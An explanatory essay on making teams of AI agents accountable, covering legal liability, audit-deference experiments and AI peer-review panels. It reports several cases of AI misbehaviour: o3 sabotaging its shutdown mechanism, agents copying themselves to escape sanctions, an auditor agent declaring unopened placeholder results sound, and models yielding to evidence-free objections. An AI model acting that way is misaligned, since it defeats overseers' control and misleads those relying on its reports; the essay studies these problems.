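That prospect gives the auditor a reason to visit the warehouse and count the stock, since missing an error could cost her firm far more than the visit. It also gives her a reason to refuse to sign. If her fee is $200,000 and she sees a 10% chance that the accounts are badly wrong, signing exposes the firm to an expected loss of $500,000, so she should withhold her opinion until the company lets her investigate further. If she signs anyway and is wrong, the bank gets some money back, up to what the firm and its insurer can pay.

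It is less clear how much audits improve when auditors face greater liability. Auditors in one country mostly face the same law, so researchers seldom have a good comparison group. Auditors who fear lawsuits may also drop risky clients, which would improve their record without improving their work. Others may collect paperwork that would look good in court but does little to find errors. Insurance also weakens the incentive to audit carefully. The Gujarat experiment doesn't settle the matter, because it changed how auditors were chosen, paid and rechecked, but not whom they had to compensate.

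### Identity, assets and deterrence

Liability only works on someone who still exists when the claim arrives, owns something a court can take, and behaves differently because they might lose it. Audit firms usually meet all three conditions, but reviewing agents have trouble meeting any of them.

An error in a set of accounts may take two years to surface. The audit firm will still have its name and licence then, but the agent that reviewed the accounts was a base model with a prompt and some documents, and its session probably ended within minutes. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) write in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* that an agent could also escape a sanction by copying itself and acquiring fresh credentials. They compare this to a "phoenix company", which the owners of a failed firm set up to carry on its business without its debts. People can't easily do the same because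 it is hard to change their bodies and relationships.

Copies of an agent also make it hard to know whom to punish. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna takes the blame whenever Betty misbehaves, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishment won't deter Betty. If each twin is happy as long as either one succeeds, punishing only one deters neither. A court would have to know how the twins' goals are related before choosing an effective penalty, and the same is true of two copies of an agent.

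An experiment by Palisade Research, described by Arbel and colleagues, offers weak evidence that this matters for real models. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when the prompt referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself". Models that resisted shutdown did so more often when told that no other copy existed. If the survival of copies makes a model less resistant to shutdown, it might also make the model less responsive to a penalty that falls on one copy.

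Assets are easier to supply. Roman slave owners could give a slave a separate fund, the *peculium*, to do business with, and were then liable only up to the value of the fund. Leibo and colleagues suggest a digital version that requires an agent to have registered capital or insurance to cover the damage it might do. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that agents deposit a bond before taking on high-stakes tasks. If an independent AI overseer finds that an agent was malicious or negligent, the bond goes to the injured party or to an insurance pool.

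Either scheme would help pay victims, although an overseer that shares the agent's blind spots may not recognise the negligence. But if the deploying company provides the money, the company bears the loss, and the agent is no worse off unless it had some use for that money.

Arbel and colleagues argue that sanctions can deter agents that don't feel fear. An agent that pursues goals already changes its plans when an approach becomes difficult or impossible, so a sanction that obstructs its goals should influence it too. This is plausible for a long-running agent that manages a budget, but much less so for a reviewer whose task ends when it submits its notes, because a fine two years later can't obstruct a goal the agent has stopped pursuing. Writing the threat into the prompt is a poor substitute, because a threat of removal made one model report more unsupported labels.

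A developer could use a court judgment as feedback for retraining the model. Leibo and colleagues list reform of this kind among the purposes of sanctions. Retraining might improve later reviews, but the developer could train on the same error without waiting for a court.

### Holding the company liable

The simplest response is to hold a company liable rather than the agents. That company then has to decide how much to spend on checking.

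Suppose a firm sells 1,000 agent-written reports a year, of which 20 contain a serious error, and each error costs it $50,000 in damages. A reviewing agent that costs $100,000 a year catches 12 of the errors, which saves $600,000. A second agent with the same base model costs another $100,000 but catches only one of the remaining eight, which saves $50,000. A person who compares the figures with the original invoices costs $150,000 and catches four of the eight, which saves $200,000. The firm should pay for one agent and the person. If customers bore the losses, the firm would save nothing in damages by paying for either.

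Liability thus gives the firm a reason to find out how many errors its reviewers catch and to avoid paying for a second reviewer that mostly repeats the first.

It is not always obvious which company should pay. Leibo and colleagues note that people tend to blame an ordinary machine's operator if the machine worked as specified and its manufacturer if it didn't, as when a car's brakes were badly installed. Agents seldom have such a clear specification. If a reviewing agent misses a fictitious invoice, the model may have reasoned badly, or the company that deployed it may have given it too few documents. The agent may also combine one company's base model with another's additional training and a third's data. It is easiest for the customer to sue the company that sold the report, which can settle with its suppliers afterwards.

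The main argument against relying on company liability is that companies can't prevent errors they can't foresee. Arbel and colleagues consider a case where a Walmart employee goes on a murderous rampage and the law can punish only Walmart. Walmart can screen and supervise its staff, but it can't watch everything they do, while the employee could choose not to commit the crime. Likewise, a company that monitored every decision an AI agent made would lose much of the benefit of using one.

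Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) give a mathematical version of this worry in *The Accountability Horizon*. They require that no participant's share of responsibility exceed what they could foresee, and that the shares account for the whole outcome. Loosely, if a doctor, a hospital and a developer could each foresee only a fifth of what a group of agents would do, their shares would add up to at most 60% and nobody would answer for the rest. They prove that no scheme for assigning responsibility to individuals can meet these requirements, along with two others, when autonomy exceeds a certain level and people and agents influence each other in a loop. The supporting tests used 3,000 synthetic groups, not real organisations.

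The law can respond by no longer requiring foresight. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes even if it took reasonable care. The firm in the example only needs a rough idea of how many reports will be wrong and what each will cost, without predicting which 20 they will be. Tibebu and Shemtaga also point to joint and several liability, under which courts can hold several defendants collectively liable for one indivisible harm.

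This reply fails if nobody can find the company or the company can't pay. Leibo and colleagues imagine an agent that earns enough to cover its own server costs and keeps running for years after its owner dies. Tomašev and colleagues would try to prevent such cases by requiring every agent, including those created by other agents, to have a digital identity tied to a verified legal owner before it could trade. The problem hardly arises for a team that writes a company's annual report, because the report names the company.

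### Holding agents liable

The law already treats some things as defendants. If a ship causes damage and its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, a court can arrest the ship and sell it to pay the claim. Leibo and colleagues suggest treating AI agents similarly. Each agent would need a registered title to operate in the economy, and a court could seize that title without anyone having to decide whether the agent is conscious.

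Tomašev and colleagues think groups of agents can act as a unit, as people do in corporations. In their example, one agent coordinates a financial analysis, while others find company filings, extract the figures and run the calculations. None of them could produce the analysis alone. It may therefore make more sense to hold the group liable than to look for the member at fault, especially because it is hard to trace responsibility through a large group.

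Arbel and colleagues use this comparison to propose a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp". People would own an A-corp and agents would run it, with the owners listed in a public register. It could hold property, sign contracts and appear in court. The agent in charge would have a secret digital key and could give other agents limited permissions, such as authority to spend up to $100. Anyone dealing with one of these agents could check its permissions, and the A-corp couldn't escape a claim by arguing that a subordinate agent had exceeded its role.

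The agents in charge would supposedly protect the A-corp's money because they need it to buy computing power and pursue their goals. They would therefore monitor subordinates and avoid lawsuits. Arbel and colleagues add that A-corps that were careless with their money would eventually run out of it and disappear, so the argument doesn't depend entirely on the agents' foresight.

An A-corp's money ultimately belongs to people, which creates problems. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that an owner whose A-corp spent money on the agents' private goals might withdraw all its assets and close it. An owner could also put in very little money, leaving victims with nothing to collect. They answer that an owner might let successful agents use some of the assets as a kind of salary, and that courts can already make owners pay personally when a company is inadequately funded. Lawmakers could also remove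 the owners' limited liability. That would protect victims, but by making a person or a company pay, which the simpler approach does from the start.

An A-corp also wouldn't make review within a team independent. If the writer and the reviewer belong to the same A-corp, the same assets cover both agents' liabilities, and the reviewer has no separate reason to object. Putting the reviewer in a second A-corp, which signs its own opinion and can lose its own assets, would be closer to an outside audit. Nobody has shown that real agents would behave as the proposal predicts. Arbel and colleagues offer an online simulation in which models respond to changes in legal payoffs, but models may treat a stated payoff mainly as an instruction.

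### How responsibility disappears between roles

Agon, a research system described in *AGON* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026), shows how a team can lose track of who should check what. Its agents have roles such as scientist, coder, auditor, reviewer and writer. In one robotics project, they developed software to choose the best of several robot-control models for each task. The human researchers had required six measures to reach statistical significance before the team could start writing a paper.

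In June 2026, the auditor reported that the team had found the best design and that the data had passed all integrity checks. It was the mildest of the project's 105 audit reports. The team then drafted a paper. But more than 30 results files for the winning design contained only placeholders, and none of the six measures had met the standard. The auditor had confirmed that the folders existed and held the right number of files, but it hadn't opened the files.

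According to the published account, the scientist relied on the auditor to check the results, the auditor treated the six-measure test as the reviewer's job, and the writer relied on the scientist. The human researchers found the problem the next morning. The account compares the team to a Chinese proverb in which one monk carries two buckets of water, two share one bucket, and three have no water.

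The researchers later gave a single model the same files and audit report, told it that it was taking over the project, and asked it to decide the next step. The model opened the files and found that the results didn't meet the standard.

This is a case report, not an experiment, and Agon itself generated it from its logs and the record of human interventions. The researchers also chose the test because the team had already failed it. The result also doesn't clearly show that working alone is better, because the single model was in effect one more reviewer, with a fresh context and a broader assignment than the auditor's. Sun and colleagues leave open whether another auditing agent or a rule enforced in software could have replaced the human. A short program that rejected empty results files would probably have caught this error.

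Human teams leave gaps like this too, as when two nurses each rely on the other to check a dose. Liability helps by making someone answer for the whole result. An audit partner who signs an opinion can't defend herself by showing that her colleagues each thought another had opened the files, so she has a reason to ask them before she signs. A developer can and should give an agent the job of asking, but calling that agent "legally responsible" doesn't create a liability that a court could enforce.

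### What a company can restore

A company that accepts liability for its agents' work can compensate people for harm almost as fully as under ordinary liability, provided it has enough money or insurance. Accepting liability can also restore much of the incentive to take care, because the company gains by improving the checks. An insurer that set premiums by risk would strengthen that incentive by asking for measurements of how many errors the checks catch.

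The company can even program the system to refuse to sign off on a report. If a reviewer estimates a 3% chance of a $1 million error, the expected loss is $30,000, and the software can hold the report whenever the expected loss exceeds the cost of delay. The reviewer doesn't need to fear anything for this to work, but its estimates must be roughly right, and nobody at the company must be able to override the hold just because the report is due.

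The company can't create a second party with something different to lose among its own agents. In an outside audit, the company wants its accounts published, while the audit firm risks its own money by approving them. With an agent team, one company both profits from releasing the report and pays for its mistakes, so if it underestimates the risk, no reviewer on the team has a separate stake in objecting. A customer who wants that protection needs a separate firm to sign the review and accept liability for it, whether that firm uses people, agents or both.

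## Do agents respond to social accountability?

Agents often change a judgement when someone disagrees with it, but social accountability can help a human reviewer even before anyone disagrees, because people who expect to justify a judgement to others whose opinion matters to them sometimes prepare more carefully. A developer can tell an agent to prepare, but the agent has no reputation of its own to protect.

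### When accountability improves judgement

Accountability doesn't reliably make people think better. According to Hall (2015), *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the psychological research and found that accountability weakens some biases and strengthens others. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability don't help. For it to help, people must know before they decide that they will have to explain themselves. They must also respect their audience, not know its views, and feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

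Suppose an associate at an audit firm is about to examine a client's unpaid bills, and a partner she respects will later question her about them. If she doesn't know what the partner thinks, she has to anticipate a range of objections, so she checks more. If she knows the partner finds the client's figure reasonable, agreeing is easier than checking. If she learns of the meeting only after filing her estimate, she will probably work out how to defend it.

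The effect of accountability also depends on what the audience judges. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reports that people in experiments generally did better when they had to explain how they reached a decision than when they answered only for the result. They searched for information more thoroughly and were less inclined to keep putting money into failing projects. But these experiments seldom told people which procedures the evaluator approved of. Audit firms do, in their manuals, so having to explain their process may encourage auditors to follow the manual even where it is inadequate.

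Professionals can also respond to accountability by telling their audience what it wants to hear. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of advertising agency staff in a simulated meeting, found that accountability sometimes led them to emphasise socially acceptable information over the most accurate.

Tetlock and Mellers point out in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* that when the evidence is ambiguous, an analyst will make some errors however strongly she is held to account. The pressure may only change which errors she makes, as with the lenient and ruthless reviewers who were equally bad at telling a true claim from a false one. An analyst who expects blame for misses will raise more false alarms, and vice versa.

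### Why engineers feel accountable for their code

Accountability can improve work before a reviewer reads it. In *Accountability in Code Review*, Alami, Jensen and Ernst (2025) interviewed 16 software engineers about why they felt answerable for the quality of their code. The engineers gave four reasons: personal standards, professional integrity (doing the job properly even when nobody enforces the rules), pride in good code, and reputation. One said major bugs would make him look bad.

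The researchers then ran four focus groups with 23 engineers, who spent an hour reviewing code together and another hour discussing reviews written by ChatGPT. In the first hour, the engineers began to treat quality as a shared responsibility. One said that when he approves a change, he is "on the line" along with its author.

The ChatGPT reviews disrupted this accountability. Several engineers thought the reviews were good, but one said he was not accountable to the model, and another said there was "no reputation in the game". Authors may therefore prepare less carefully for a model than for a colleague. But one engineer said that if a model reviewed her code, she would be the only person responsible for it, which could make some authors more careful.

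The engineers only reported how they felt, and the study didn't measure whether they wrote worse code for a machine reviewer. The focus group participants also came from a freelancing site, so they probably had little reputation at stake with one another. The focus groups met in February 2024, and engineers may respect current models' reviews more.

### Whose objections move an agent

The engineers were people reacting to a model. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (Wang, 2026) instead tested how a model playing a senior associate at an audit firm reacts when other people object to its work.

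The agent had to estimate how much a fictional manufacturer should set aside for unpaid bills, obsolete stock or warranty claims. In each of six cases, the manufacturer had set aside less than the audit team expected. In one case, its allowance for unpaid bills was $850,000, while the team expected between $1.9 million and $2 million. Before giving its estimate, the agent saw management's explanation, either alone or with three supporting documents.

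Wang then replied to each estimate with the same set of follow-up messages, one per run, which produced 9,050 responses. In most of the messages, someone said that the estimate was too high or too low, gave no reason or evidence, and asked the agent to reconsider. This person was the partner in charge of the audit, a fellow senior associate, a reviewer from another audit firm, or the client's chief financial officer (CFO).

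The experiment covered 12 settings, each a model at a particular level of reasoning. The models came from the GPT-6 (OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic), Gemma (Google) and Qwen (Alibaba) families. Wang measured changes on a scale where 0 is the client's figure and 100 is the middle of the audit team's expected range. In the unpaid-bills case, 10 points is $110,000.

The table shows the average change for six of the settings, first when the challenger called the estimate too high and then when the challenger called it too low. Negative numbers indicate moves towards the client's figure.

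| Model | Partner | Fellow associate | Outside reviewer | Client's CFO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 / +8 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −7 / +16 | 0 / +7 | 0 / +6 | 0 / 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4 / +10 | −4 / +5 | −1 / +3 | 0 / 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −20 / +30 | −1 / 0 | −2 / +3 | 0 / 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −32 / +30 | −14 / +13 | −20 / +17 | −12 / +4 |
| Gemma 4 31B, reasoning off | −52 / +39 | −17 / +29 | −45 / +43 | 0 / +2 |

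The partner's objection changed at least some estimates in all 12 settings, and objections from the fellow associate and the outside reviewer did so in 11. The CFO had much less influence. When the CFO called the estimate too high, as a client who wants higher profits would, the GPT-6 models, Opus and Sonnet never lowered their estimates. Haiku lowered its estimate in about a third of trials and Qwen in about a quarter.

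Wang included the outside reviewer to find out whether agents simply defer to members of their own firm. They don't seem to, because the outsider moved estimates at least as much as the fellow associate did. The agents seem to distinguish between people with a stake in the result and people without one.

The GPT-6 models and Opus changed their estimates almost entirely in the cautious direction, usually back to the audit team's expectation. Most of the others changed theirs in whichever direction the challenger pushed. The cases have no correct answer, so a single change isn't necessarily a mistake. But Sonnet usually lowered its estimate when the partner called it too high and raised the same estimate when the partner called it too low, and those changes can't both be improvements.

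The agents also changed their estimates in response to evidence. Before any challenge, the supporting documents had moved their estimates 20 to 70 points towards the client's figure in most settings. Auditing standards call for this kind of response, since an estimate should change in response to new evidence, not mere disagreement.

When agents revised an estimate after a challenge, they usually worked out the new figure from the case materials and didn't mention the challenger. If one agent reviews another's work and the first agent defers in this way, a person reading the audit file might think the two reached the same conclusion independently.

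### Career hints and praise

Wang also added career inducements to some messages. The partner said that promotions were coming up and that the agent was the front runner. The CFO said that the company would be hiring and had been impressed by the agent's work. The agents changed their estimates less when the messages included these inducements, though an ambitious employee might take either as a reason to agree.

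Part of this effect came from adding any sentence to the objection, even an irrelevant one. When the partner only objected, Sonnet moved an average of 25 points toward the objection. When the partner also mentioned that a meeting had moved to Thursday and that a conference room was booked, Sonnet moved 10 points. When the partner added the promotion hint instead, Sonnet moved two points.

Praise may explain much of the rest, since both hints complimented the agent. In an earlier version of the control message, the partner said the working papers were in good order, and this reduced yielding without mentioning a career. Compared with that message, the promotion hint had a significant further effect in only four settings, none of them involving GPT-6, Opus or Sonnet. We can't tell whether those three models were resisting the inducement or just standing by work the partner had praised.

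There is better evidence that the agents recognised the CFO's hint as improper. Opus called it a threat to independence in every trial and escalated the matter in 97% of them. Opus never described the partner's promotion hint that way, and escalated it in only 19% of trials. The accounting profession's code of ethics also lists a job with the client as a threat, but not a promotion within the firm. The models probably learned these rules from text, which is useful, but they could apply them without wanting a promotion.

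### Human auditors under pressure

Human auditors also yield to pressure from superiors. In a 2001 experiment by Lord and DeZoort, which Wang cites, auditors were more willing to sign off on a materially misstated balance when a superior told them to. Pressure from peers made no significant difference. In other studies, pressure from clients led auditors to propose smaller corrections, although very strong pressure led some to propose larger ones. Evidence on the effect of career concerns is mixed, and in one study they made auditors more conservative about important clients.

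Agents therefore look better than people at resisting the client and worse at resisting their peers. But no human auditors attempted Wang's task, and the peer pressure in the human experiment came from what colleagues seemed to consider normal, whereas Wang's fellow associate openly asked the agent to reconsider. The classic human experiments also pushed auditors only towards leniency, so they can't show whether auditors would have become more cautious just as readily.

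The resistance to clients may not extend far beyond this experiment either. The CFO in Wang's experiment gave no argument, while a real one would probably have several. Wang also cites an experiment by Balakavi in which an agent assessing sales leads heard claims from a representative with an interest in the outcome. When those claims conflicted with the written records, the agent nearly always followed the claims.

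### Deference without preparation

Psychologists distinguish between going along with someone to win their approval and going along because their opinion is taken as evidence. Wang argues that only the second reason can apply to an agent, because an agent has nothing to gain or lose.

Wang's experiment shows whose objections matter but doesn't show why, and training is another possible explanation. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. A model can learn from this to give way when someone objects, even if the objection contains no useful information.

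In either case, the agent reacts to an objection it has already received, whereas the associate who expects to meet a partner on Friday goes through the invoices on Wednesday and may find an error the partner would never have asked about. Wang's agents heard from the challenger only after giving an estimate, and each challenger's opinion was clear. Based on Lerner and Tetlock's research, we would expect people to conform or become defensive under those conditions.

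To test whether agents prepare for scrutiny, a researcher could warn some reviewing agents that someone with unknown views will question their reasoning, then compare their catch rates and false-alarm rates with those of unwarned agents. The warning might have some effect, since prompts that praised caution made one small model write more hidden reasoning. But telling agents to list the likely objections and check each one might work just as well without an imaginary audience.

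Reputation also requires someone to remember past work. Wang's agents started every case afresh, so nothing they did in one case could affect how anyone treated them in the next. A developer could record each reviewing agent's misses and false alarms across cases to help people decide which reviewer to trust with which work, even if the record didn't change the agent's behavior. Showing the agent its past mistakes could also help, but probably because they would show it what to look for, much as a specific reminder about famous names worked better than a threat.

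When people share a task, reputation also discourages them from leaving the work to others. Agents can leave checks to each other too, as they did with the Agon project's empty results files. People do this to save effort, but an agent may skip a check because it reads that someone else has approved the data and treats this as a fact.

In a controlled test, a developer could give all reviewers the same documents, but tell some that they are the only check and others that two more agents will check the documents after them. If the second group caught fewer errors, the developer should stop telling reviewers about each other.

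Telling agents to treat any unsupported challenge as a request for evidence, not as a reason to revise, might reduce deference more directly. Wang proposes this rule but hasn't tested whether it works. Agents should still give way when someone produces evidence, such as a missing invoice. Wang also recommends saving the whole exchange so that later readers can see who asked for a change.

### Does it matter if review stops being social?

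Some programmers think the main purpose of code review is social. In *What Is Code Review For?*, Glyph argues that people are bad at spotting bugs because they tire and can't concentrate on more than about 400 lines at a time. Glyph would leave catching bugs to automated tests and security scanners, and have reviewers look for recurring mistakes, teach newcomers how the team works, and learn from what newcomers know.

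Glyph concludes that people can't rely on code review to check what language models write, because the models "are not social actors". A colleague learns from repeated corrections, so a reviewer can gradually worry less about mistakes the colleague used to make. He says that a model can't learn this way, and that adding instructions to its prompt is a poor substitute for memory. He recommends adding an automatic test whenever a model makes an error, so that the same error can't pass again.

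Monperrus, in *The End of Code Review*, also thinks that having people review model-written code won't work, but he wants other agents to do it instead. He argues that people will approve plausible code without really examining it, and that they can't read as fast as agents write. He claims that agents can serve every goal of review, including finding defects, enforcing standards and passing on knowledge, at lower cost. To pass on knowledge, for example, an agent could explain an unfamiliar part of the program to a newcomer on request.

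Monperrus accepts that teams would lose some informal conversation, and suggests replacing it with mentoring, design discussions and pair programming. He would also keep human approval for high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture and regulated code, where a named person has to answer for the decision.

Review by colleagues also causes social strain that agents could reduce. Alami, Cassee and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement in Code Review*, interviewed 20 engineers and found that some responded to criticism from peers by avoiding it or becoming defensive. Reviews by a model seemed less emotionally taxing, though their length could make them more effort to read. An engineer who isn't worried about looking foolish may admit a mistake more easily.

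Monperrus's claim that agents can already replace human reviewers is harder to accept. His paper has no new data and leaves a controlled comparison of how many defects agents and people find to future research. He also calls agent reviews deterministic, but when Wang repeated part of the audit experiment with Haiku, the share of estimates that changed rose by eight percentage points.

In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code changes that agents suggested and 56.5% of those that people suggested. Agents made over three times as many suggestions, so developers adopted about 14,500 changes from each group. More than 95% of the agents' comments were about defects or improvements to the code, while people also asked questions and shared knowledge.

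Over half of the agents' rejected suggestions were either wrong or concerned problems that developers fixed another way, so much of the gap in adoption probably has nothing to do with accountability. The rest might reflect developers feeling free to ignore a machine. Agents reviewed agent-written code in only 928 of these conversations, and in 94% of those, the same agent had written the code.

The loss matters when a person writes the work, because replacing her colleagues with an agent could remove one of her reasons to check it before anyone else sees it. An agent has no concern for reputation to lose, and Glyph's automatic tests would improve its draft more than an audience would. A company can still ask a person to submit the agent's work under her own name and explain it to colleagues. She would then have the same reason to check the work that the associate had to pull the invoices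 on Wednesday, but the company would need to give her enough time to do it.

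## How do panels of AI reviewers compare with human peer reviewers?

A panel of eight AI reviewers scores papers about as well as two or three human reviewers, and experts rate the best AI reviewers' criticisms at least as highly as those of good human reviewers. But AI reviewers repeat one another more than people do, so each extra one adds less. Most studies measure how closely AI reviews match human ones, so it is harder to say which kind of panel catches more real errors.

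### Agreeing with people and finding errors

Scoring AI reviewers by how well they agree with human reviewers can favor the one that catches fewer errors. Suppose a paper has ten errors and its human reviewers report three of them. One AI reviewer reports the same three and nothing else, so it agrees perfectly with the human reviewers but has a catch rate of 30%. Another reports only one of those three, plus five that the human reviewers missed. Its catch rate is 60%, but it would score lower on agreement.

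*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared models with human experts on cancer research papers. A human evaluator found four errors in how the papers presented their results. GPT-5 found only one of these, but it also found three that the human had missed.

Many criticisms from human reviewers, such as that a paper is unoriginal or needs another experiment, aren't about errors. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) found that human reviewers criticised a lack of novelty more heavily than AI reviewers did. An AI reviewer that leaves out this complaint has overlooked a weakness that people noted without missing an error.

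Human verdicts are also inconsistent. In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent about 10% of its submissions to two separate committees. Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*). Even an AI reviewer that judged every paper perfectly would therefore often disagree with such a committee.

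### Eight models on one panel

Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026) ran the largest direct test of an AI panel in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*. They had eight models from different families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Kimi, review 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences. They then compared the results with each stage of the human review: the first reviews, the authors' replies, the reviewers' discussion, and the decision of the area chair, a senior researcher who weighs the reviews.

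Individually, the models did well. Their scores agreed with a human reviewer's about as closely as another human's did, and Kimi K3 came closest. But all eight together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, because their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as people's. (This figure counts ordinary human reviewers, whose errors also overlap somewhat, so it differs from the effective number of independent raters.)

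That is still a respectable result. Machine-learning conferences usually assign three or four reviewers to each paper, so eight models could provide most of a normal panel's scoring accuracy, probably at much lower cost. But the AI panel gained disappointingly little from having eight models.

All eight models also missed between 33% and 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. People miss most of each other's criticisms too, so this is less bad than it sounds. In the study by Kim, Yoon and colleagues, one human reviewer raised only about 26% of the points that another had raised about the same paper. The two studies used different papers and different methods of matching criticisms, so we can't calculate how eight people would have done on Wei's papers. Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) also notes that the main measure of missed weaknesses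 didn't count valid concerns that only the models raised.

When the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but did not match the human ratings any better. Their shared errors also persisted through the authors' replies and the discussion. Similarly, in the debates on exam questions, agents could come to agree without becoming more accurate.

Wei and colleagues then had nine AI systems act as area chairs. All nine recommended accepting one paper that the conference had rejected when they read AI reviews of it, but most recommended rejecting it when they read the human reviews. Across all submissions, all nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews and on 5.8% when they read human ones.

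This comparison favours the human reviews because the conference based its decisions on them, so an AI chair that reads them will reach the same decision more often. Some of the conference's decisions were probably also mistaken. The 11.2% is therefore a poor estimate of how often the AI chairs were wrong, but it does mean a unanimous vote among nine of them is weaker evidence than it looks.

Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including using more varied models, pointing out weaknesses the panel had missed, and discouraging conformity. None both made the reviewers' judgements independent and improved the panel's scores. They conclude that AI reviews are useful for raising concerns, but a panel shouldn't score papers without a person involved.

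Shared errors could also make a panel easier to fool. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, found that asking a language model to rewrite a paper could significantly raise its scores from AI reviewers. Wording that raises one model's scores may well raise the others' too, so adding more models wouldn't provide much protection.

### What experts thought of individual criticisms

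Kim, Yoon and colleagues had scientists rate criticisms from both human and AI reviewers instead of treating the human reviews as the right answer. The 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The human criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers, and the AI criticisms came from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Each model could open the manuscript, supplementary files and code and search the web, but the researchers blocked the publishers' sites so that it couldn't find the published reviews.

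The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct. They rated the significance of each correct criticism from 0 to 2, and for those with at least some significance, they judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. They also chose the best and worst human reviewer of each paper. The last column shows the share of criticisms that were correct, highly significant and well supported.

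| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0–2) | Enough evidence | Met all three standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human reviewer | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer, but their correct ones were more significant. GPT-5.2 beat the best human reviewer on the combined standard (p = 0.009), while the other two models were statistically indistinguishable from that reviewer. When the scientists compared whole reviews, they judged GPT-5.2's at least as good as the best human review on 48.6% of papers.

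Three limitations make the AI reviewers' lead less certain. Only the AI reviewers were instructed to support every criticism with quotations. The scientists could also probably tell which reviews came from models, because those reviews had a distinctive structure. And when two scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed on its correctness 86% of the time but on its significance only 60% of the time.

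The AI reviewers could also make at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviewers averaged about nine. Kim, Yoon and colleagues call this a stricter test for the AI, but the limit also lets a reviewer leave out weak criticisms. Their later, automated benchmark suggests that this had little effect on the results. When they let a newer model, GPT-5.4, make up to 15 criticisms, the share that met all three standards stayed at about 95%. The model also raised 42% of the good human criticisms, up from 27%.

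A single AI reviewer covered 27% of a human reviewer's criticisms, about the same as another human did. Three AI reviewers together commented on 83% of the parts of the paper that people had criticised but made only 46% of the human criticisms, so they often objected to something else in the same part.

About 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms did not appear in any human review. The scientists judged 82% of these to be correct, nearly the same share as for the AI criticisms that human reviewers had also made. Scoring the AI reviewers by their agreement with human reviews would have given them no credit for any of these additional criticisms.

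The AI reviewers overlapped much more with each other than the human reviewers did. If we pick one criticism from each of two AI reviews of the same paper, the chance that they make the same point is about 21%, compared with about 3% for two human reviews. Part of this difference comes from length, since the human reviews were about twice as long. Suppose two reviewers share a quarter of their criticisms. If each lists four, one of the 16 possible pairs will match (6%). If each lists eight, two of the 64 will match (3%). Length could therefore account for roughly a factor of two, but the actual gap was about sixfold. A second AI reviewer therefore adds much less than its quality would suggest.

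### Strict readers who don't know the field

The scientists' most common complaint about the AI reviewers, made in 54 comments, was that they lacked knowledge of a field's norms. One of GPT-5.2's criticisms was that a particle physics paper from CERN did not publish enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. The expert agreed that the details were missing but said that CERN keeps them internal and nobody expects authors to release them.

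Another 37 comments were about AI reviewers claiming that something was missing when it was in the paper. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a study of future air quality for not correcting a known bias in climate models, although the paper described the correction over several lines and gave an equation for it. Kim, Yoon and colleagues attribute such mistakes to models losing track of earlier material when they read many files.

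The AI reviewers were better at tedious work. The scientists most often praised them for checking statistics and methods (45 comments) and for reading the authors' code (28 comments). In one paper on quantum physics, GPT-5.2 compared the equations with the algorithm and the code and found that a reader couldn't tell which version of the method the authors had used. No other reviewer had checked this. The expert was impressed and admitted that they don't usually read code because it takes so long.

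This division suggests using AI reviewers alongside people, as Kim, Yoon and colleagues also recommend. A specialist can say whether an omission matters in her field, and a model can read 300 code files. But if three models are weak on a field's customs in the same way, their reviews may all include the same unreasonable demand, and an editor could mistake that agreement for confirmation.

### Which reviews people prefer

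Other studies ask judges to compare whole reviews. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with reviews that well-paid experts had written and that editors and authors had considered unusually good. They report that the AI reviews were better on every measure they could construct. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, reports that the judges, an AI model and former journal editors, usually chose the AI review without knowing who had written each one.

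Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, doubts that these judges could assess the reviews properly. The AI judge was ChatGPT, which may reason like the model that wrote the reviews. The editors hadn't read the papers as closely as an author or a dedicated reviewer would, so they might not have noticed when a well-written objection was wrong. This concern is serious because expert personas made answers sound more expert without making them more accurate.

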